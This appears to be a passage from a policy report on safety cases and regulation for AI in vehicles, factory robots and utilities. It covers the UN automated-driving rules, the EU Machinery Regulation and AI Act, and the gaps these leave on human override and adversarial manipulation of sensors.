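A safety case describes a machine and its surroundings at one point in time. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that the owner of an AI system may not control when it changes, because an outside supplier can update the model without notice. Old test results then apply to a model that is no longer in use. Owners can reduce this problem by insisting on a fixed version, and they can decide in advance which events require them to review which claims.

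| Event | What engineers must review in the robot case |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain or update the detector | All 30,000 test approaches |
| The factory speeds up the arm or fits a heavier tool | Stopping times, collision forces and both distances |
| Staff get new work clothes, or the hall opens to visitors | Whether people still resemble those in the tests |
| Someone moves, adjusts or bypasses the scanner | Coverage of every route to the arm |
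| Researchers publish an attack on a similar camera system or scanner | Assumptions about what one action can defeat |
| AI agents learn to do what once took an expert | Every effort rating that relied on scarce experts |

The factory can also check its own log for signs of problems that nobody has announced. Each time the scanner stops the arm for a person whom the detector didn't report, the log records a miss without an injury. At 200 approaches a day and at most one miss in 10,000, the factory should expect an average of no more than 0.14 such misses a week. Three in one week would happen by chance about once in 2,400 weeks. Whether the cause is an attacker, a dirty lens or a new uniform, the claim about the detector is no longer credible, and the engineers should review it before the scanner fails too.

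Security updates may be needed sooner than engineers can retest the detector. After the December result, the NCSC's Haigh advised organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Repeating the detector's tests at 200 approaches a day would take 150 days. If every update reopens the whole safety case, the factory must either run software with a known weakness or run a robot without a valid case. Engineers can reduce this problem by keeping the scanner and its wiring separate from everything that needs frequent updates. They can then patch the AI's computer the same afternoon and leave the arm at 0.1 m/s until the detector has passed its tests again.

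## What regulators and standards require

Whether an outsider must review a safety case, and can keep the machine out of use, depends on the sector. Automated vehicles face the most detailed new rules. In factories, EU law will require an outside assessment of some AI safety functions from January 2027. Utilities have mostly received voluntary advice on AI, although some older binding rules apply whatever software they use.

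### The UN rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles adopted two texts on automated driving systems (ADS). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 has essentially the same technical requirements but falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, decide how to write those requirements into their own law. Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States supported the rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

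UN Regulation 185 can't enter into force before late January 2027, because governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). It fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The EU already has binding rules for fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022).

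Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, centres on the safety case, in which the manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk under stated operating conditions. The evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real-road driving, and the manufacturer must show that its simulator is credible. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and controlling risks from development through to daily use. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically.

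Once the vehicles are on the road, the manufacturer must monitor them, notify the authorities promptly of critical events and periodically report wider trends. Each vehicle also records safety-related data, but this data would reveal a spoofed object only if it included raw sensor readings.

The draft requires an automated driving system (ADS) to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States. The draft doesn't define how to measure this, so an assessor of the Santa Monica collision could excuse or fault the car depending on how fast they assume such a driver would have been going.

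The vagueness is partly deliberate. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of UN vehicle documents, reproduces the minutes of a March 2026 meeting at which a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. Other gaps look accidental. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) records that by September the United Kingdom had found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provision. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end networks, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why such a network caused an accident.

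### Takeover and remote staff under the UN rules

Some automated vehicles need a fallback user, a person on board who must take over when prompted. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, explains that the vehicle must check that this person is ready before it hands over control. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft regulation requires a continuous check that the user is "awake" and "correctly seated", without defining either term. A user can meet both conditions without knowing that there is a lorry alongside.

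If nobody responds, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for a minimal risk condition. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) proposes guidance clarifying that vehicles must aim to stop in a safe location whether or not they have a fallback user. Under the draft, a vehicle should remain stationary after a collision unless a "road safety agent" directs it to move. If the Cruise car in San Francisco had followed this rule, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. The Alliance objects that help may be far away in parts of the United States, which matters if the car has stopped on a railway crossing.

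The rules are less settled for cases where a user wants to take over without being asked. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council warned in autumn 2026 that one provision could be misread as requiring the automated driving system (ADS) to start a handover whenever a user requests it. If a vehicle needs no fallback user, they want it to start a handover only if it can establish that the person is available to drive. They also propose that the ADS give up control gradually and take it back if the user is not controlling the vehicle safely.

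The proposal would protect a passenger who wakes up and grabs the wheel, but it would also let the software overrule a driver based on its own perception. If a laser makes the lidar detect an obstacle that isn't there, the ADS might resist a driver who is correctly steering through the empty space. The proposal would therefore weaken human override when an adversarial error makes it most necessary, unless the vehicle can judge the driver's control without the sensors under attack.

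Regulation 185 refers to remote roles 19 times, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), but defines only remote termination, which disables the automated driving until someone lifts the order. Draft guidance would explain that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" both mean support for a vehicle that continues to do all the driving itself. The United Kingdom has proposed separate definitions for remote termination, fleet management, assistance and driving. It also suggests considering requirements for what a vehicle does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

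### Cybersecurity in a separate regulation

The main regulation on attacks against vehicles is UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in 2021. A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system. It must then show the approval authority that it has assessed the risks to a particular type of vehicle and tested the protections. An annex lists threats the manufacturer must consider, including interference with sensors. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars and lorries since July 2024.

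The two assessments overlap in their reporting requirements, at least on paper. GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force for Regulation 155 reviewed the GTR's cybersecurity requirements in April 2026 and considered remote operation. Draft guidance on the ADS rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for reports of any cybersecurity threat to an onboard computer that matters for safety, in line with Regulation 155 in countries that apply it. The draft deletes an earlier item on manipulation of the ADS control channel.

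A printed false sign does not threaten an onboard computer in the usual sense, so it may fall outside this reporting. An assessor could still ask about such signs under the ADS rules, because the safety case must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations and researchers have published the attack. But neither assessment appears to require the manufacturer to add the harm from a reusable attack to the harm expected from ordinary driving, so a manufacturer could hold both approvals without knowing the total harm to expect.

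### The position in the United States

American support for the GTR does not make it American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for incorporating all or part of an adopted text, and to give written notice if it finds it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

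No US federal rule requires a vehicle manufacturer to submit a safety case, partly for legal reasons. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective, and manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet them. NHTSA investigates defects once vehicles are in use. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff to approve safety cases in advance.

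On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on updated voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, and it will accept comments until 31 July 2027. Binding rules on remote staff come from the states, most clearly from California. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. If it passed before NHTSA issued binding rules on remote assistance, the United States could have fewer enforceable rules in this area than it has now.

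Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that nearly forty comments to NHTSA identified provisions that may be outdated, including requirements for manual controls. A steering wheel serves little purpose in a robotaxi whose passengers may not be able to drive. But in a car without a wheel or pedals, a passenger can only ask the software to stop, unless the designer provides a stop control that works the brakes independently of the software.

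No federal standard covers resistance to manipulation, but NHTSA can treat a weakness as a safety defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. Nobody seems to have tested whether obeying a false printed sign also counts as a safety defect.

### Factories: the Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 to anyone who places machinery on the EU market. The manufacturer must assess the risks, compile a technical file and declare that the machine conforms. It can do this alone for most machinery, but it needs a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, if a safety function depends on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

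In the original robot cell, a neural network determined when the arm had to slow down for a person. Whether that cell would need a notified body depends on what "self-evolving" means, and the wording leaves open to dispute whether the term covers a network that learned before sale and no longer changes. In the repaired cell, the certified laser scanner performs the safety function, so the question mostly no longer arises. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers a commercial reason to choose the design that is also easier to defend in a safety case.

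The regulation requires that people be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times and that the machine stay within its defined task and movement space. Most machines also need an emergency stop. The manufacturer must ensure that the machine records data on its safety-related decisions and keeps the data for a year, which would help an investigator find out why an arm failed to slow down.

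Two provisions address deliberate manipulation. One requires safety-relevant signals, software and data to be protected against accidental or intentional corruption, and requires the machine to collect evidence of interference. The other requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Only the second is likely to cover a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern, because the shirt corrupts no signal and changes no software. After years of published research on such patterns, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, but the regulation contains no test for how much resistance is enough.

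ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots and robot cells, is voluntary. If the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, however, manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow it, because a machine that meets the standard is presumed to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 gives detailed requirements for stop functions and separation distances, and adds cybersecurity requirements where a breach could affect the robot's safety. It has no specific method for judging whether a neural network detects people reliably enough.

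### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, has more explicit wording on override and manipulation than any of these rules. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article also names automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the context.

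Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must make high-risk systems resilient to errors and to attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, the protections must address poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

The 2026 Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed these duties. The Act also treats the sectors differently, and it applies least directly to the machines whose adversarial errors are best documented.

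| Where the AI is used | How Articles 14 and 15 apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and in road traffic management | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts, if the product needs an outside assessment | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the Commission can add under the Machinery Regulation | Depends on the Commission |
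| Cars and lorries | The Commission must take them into account when it writes vehicle rules | Depends on the Commission |

The machinery row reflects the political agreement that the EU institutions announced in May 2026. Manufacturers had lobbied for it to avoid two overlapping assessments. The agreement makes sense only if the Commission carries over the substance of Article 15. Otherwise, a maker of robot cells has to interpret "malicious attempts" without the Act's list of attacks.

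In its explanatory text, the Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as utilities, as systems that protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. An AI that detects dangerous pressure would be covered, but an AI that runs the pumps might not be, even though it can cause that pressure. Developers of AI for critical infrastructure also normally assess their own systems, without a notified body.

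### Utilities: voluntary advice and older binding rules

The most specific advice for utilities comes from principles that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. Owners don't have to follow them or show anyone that they have. The agencies recommend having a person decide wherever an AI's action could affect safety, setting thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, and designing the system so the process stays safe if the AI fails. The thresholds should trigger that return automatically, since the agencies warn that operators may notice trouble too late.

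The owner has to choose the numbers. In the earlier example, an AI ran a vessel at 8.5 bar, the shutdown acted at 9 bar, and a cooling failure raised the pressure by 0.05 bar per second. If the plant returns to the conventional controller at 8.7 bar, the switch happens 4 s after the failure, and that controller has 6 s to act before the shutdown. A threshold of 8.9 bar would leave it only 2 s. Either threshold works only if an attacker who falsifies the AI's pressure reading can't also falsify the reading that triggers the switch.

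Some binding rules apply to AI without mentioning it. In North America, the NERC Critical Infrastructure Protection standards govern the computers that operate the high-voltage grid. They cover equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and auditors can check compliance. They would cover an AI that balances loads in real time, but not one that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Owners of covered systems must control access and document changes. They don't have to show that an AI decides correctly when its input is false but physically plausible. The standards mostly don't cover local distribution networks, such as the one where Xia simulated false solar data.

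US chemical plants with large amounts of hazardous substances must follow the process safety rule of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. Before changing a process's technology, the employer must review the effect on safety in writing. Replacing a conventional controller with an AI should trigger this review. But once the AI is running, it could raise a vessel's pressure within limits that the plant has already approved. That would probably not trigger a new review, even though it shortens the process safety time. IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of safety instrumented systems, the type of system that the TRITON malware later attacked.

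Larger US water systems must assess their risks, including those to automated control systems, every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency that they have done so. The law does not require them to submit the assessment itself.

### Technical standards for AI in safety work

Standards bodies have begun to supply some of the methods that these laws leave out. These methods are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

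| Document | What it asks for | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), for AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI, suitable training data, and an argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable | Mostly left to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), the report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted | Nothing binding; it sorts AI by its role and by how far existing methods can verify it | Describes the problem and finds existing methods insufficient |
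| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its planned successor | Requirements in place of descriptions, with guidance and examples | Depends on the final text |
| UL 4600, for vehicles and other machines that work without human supervision | A full safety case, independent assessment, and indicators that show in service whether its claims still hold | The safety case has to cover security failures that affect safety |

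UL 4600 comes closest to the method the UN adopted for cars. It lists topics a safety case must address and common mistakes to avoid, but sets no pass mark for road performance. A manufacturer can therefore conform with a mediocre vehicle if it argues the safety case well and the assessor accepts that the risk is tolerable.

### Outcome-based rules and their critics

The UN driving rules require a vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve and demonstrate this. The AAMVA (2026), the association of North American motor vehicle administrators, supports this approach over prescriptive rules. Adversarial errors are a good reason to prefer it, because a fixed test based on the older sticker attacks would have missed the false signs that Ma and colleagues designed later. An assessor of a safety case can ask about new attacks without waiting for a new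 law.

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides that its vehicle is safe enough. It wants independent verification, enforceable vehicle standards alongside the safety case, and accident reports that include the distance driven and whether remote assistance was used. In a 2024 survey it cites, 79% of US adults supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles.

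The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the GTR but wants more freedom in applying it. It wants manufacturers to be able to use their own employees as independent reviewers if they are organisationally separate. It also opposes approval before sale, partly because, it says, no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the GTR envisages. If this is true, it is also a reason to distrust the approvals that other countries will issue under Regulation 185. The Alliance also fears that courts could use a company's safety documents against it. This matters because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be read out in court.

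Consumer Reports and the Alliance agree that nobody has defined how to measure a "competent and careful" driver. Consumer Reports concludes that NHTSA should define the standard before relying on it, while the Alliance would use the absence of unreasonable risk until research shows how to measure driver competence and care. "Unreasonable risk" is also undefined, but it has a history in US law.

A vision test would set a useful minimum, and a manufacturer could still combine it with a safety case. But the most valuable provision against an adversary may be an optional one in the GTR, which allows each country to run its own confirmatory tests. An assessor who tests a vehicle on the track with a sign the manufacturer has never seen learns something that no document can provide. The Alliance wants clear limits on such tests, which would make them fairer to manufacturers but also easier to prepare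 for.

Frequent software updates will intensify the disagreement. The Netherlands proposed in October 2026 that authorities audit how a company manages its AI instead of approving each updated model again. Companies could then fix a known weakness quickly, but a retrained model might reach the road before anyone outside the company had tested it. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules the beginning of an evolving framework. The rules will soon have to change to address how updated models are checked.

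### Gaps in the rules

| Area | What binds | Gap on human override | Gap on deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles under the UN rules | Regulation 155 now; Regulation 185 from late January 2027 at the earliest | Most remote roles are undefined, and no specific requirement covers the loss of remote support | A false sign may fall between the safety and security assessments |
| Vehicles in the United States | Federal standards that manufacturers certify themselves; state permits | No federal rule on remote assistance | No federal standard for perception under attack |
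| Factories in the EU | The Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 | A stop must exist, but nobody has to measure whether people use it in time | No test for how well a detector must resist misleading patterns |
| Utilities in the United States | Grid, process safety and water rules that do not mention AI | Human decision points and thresholds for leaving AI control are voluntary | No duty to test an AI with false readings that agree with one another |
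| Utilities in the EU | The AI Act for safety components, from 2 December 2027 | AI that runs equipment may not count as a safety component | The Act names adversarial examples but sets no pass mark, and developers normally assess themselves |
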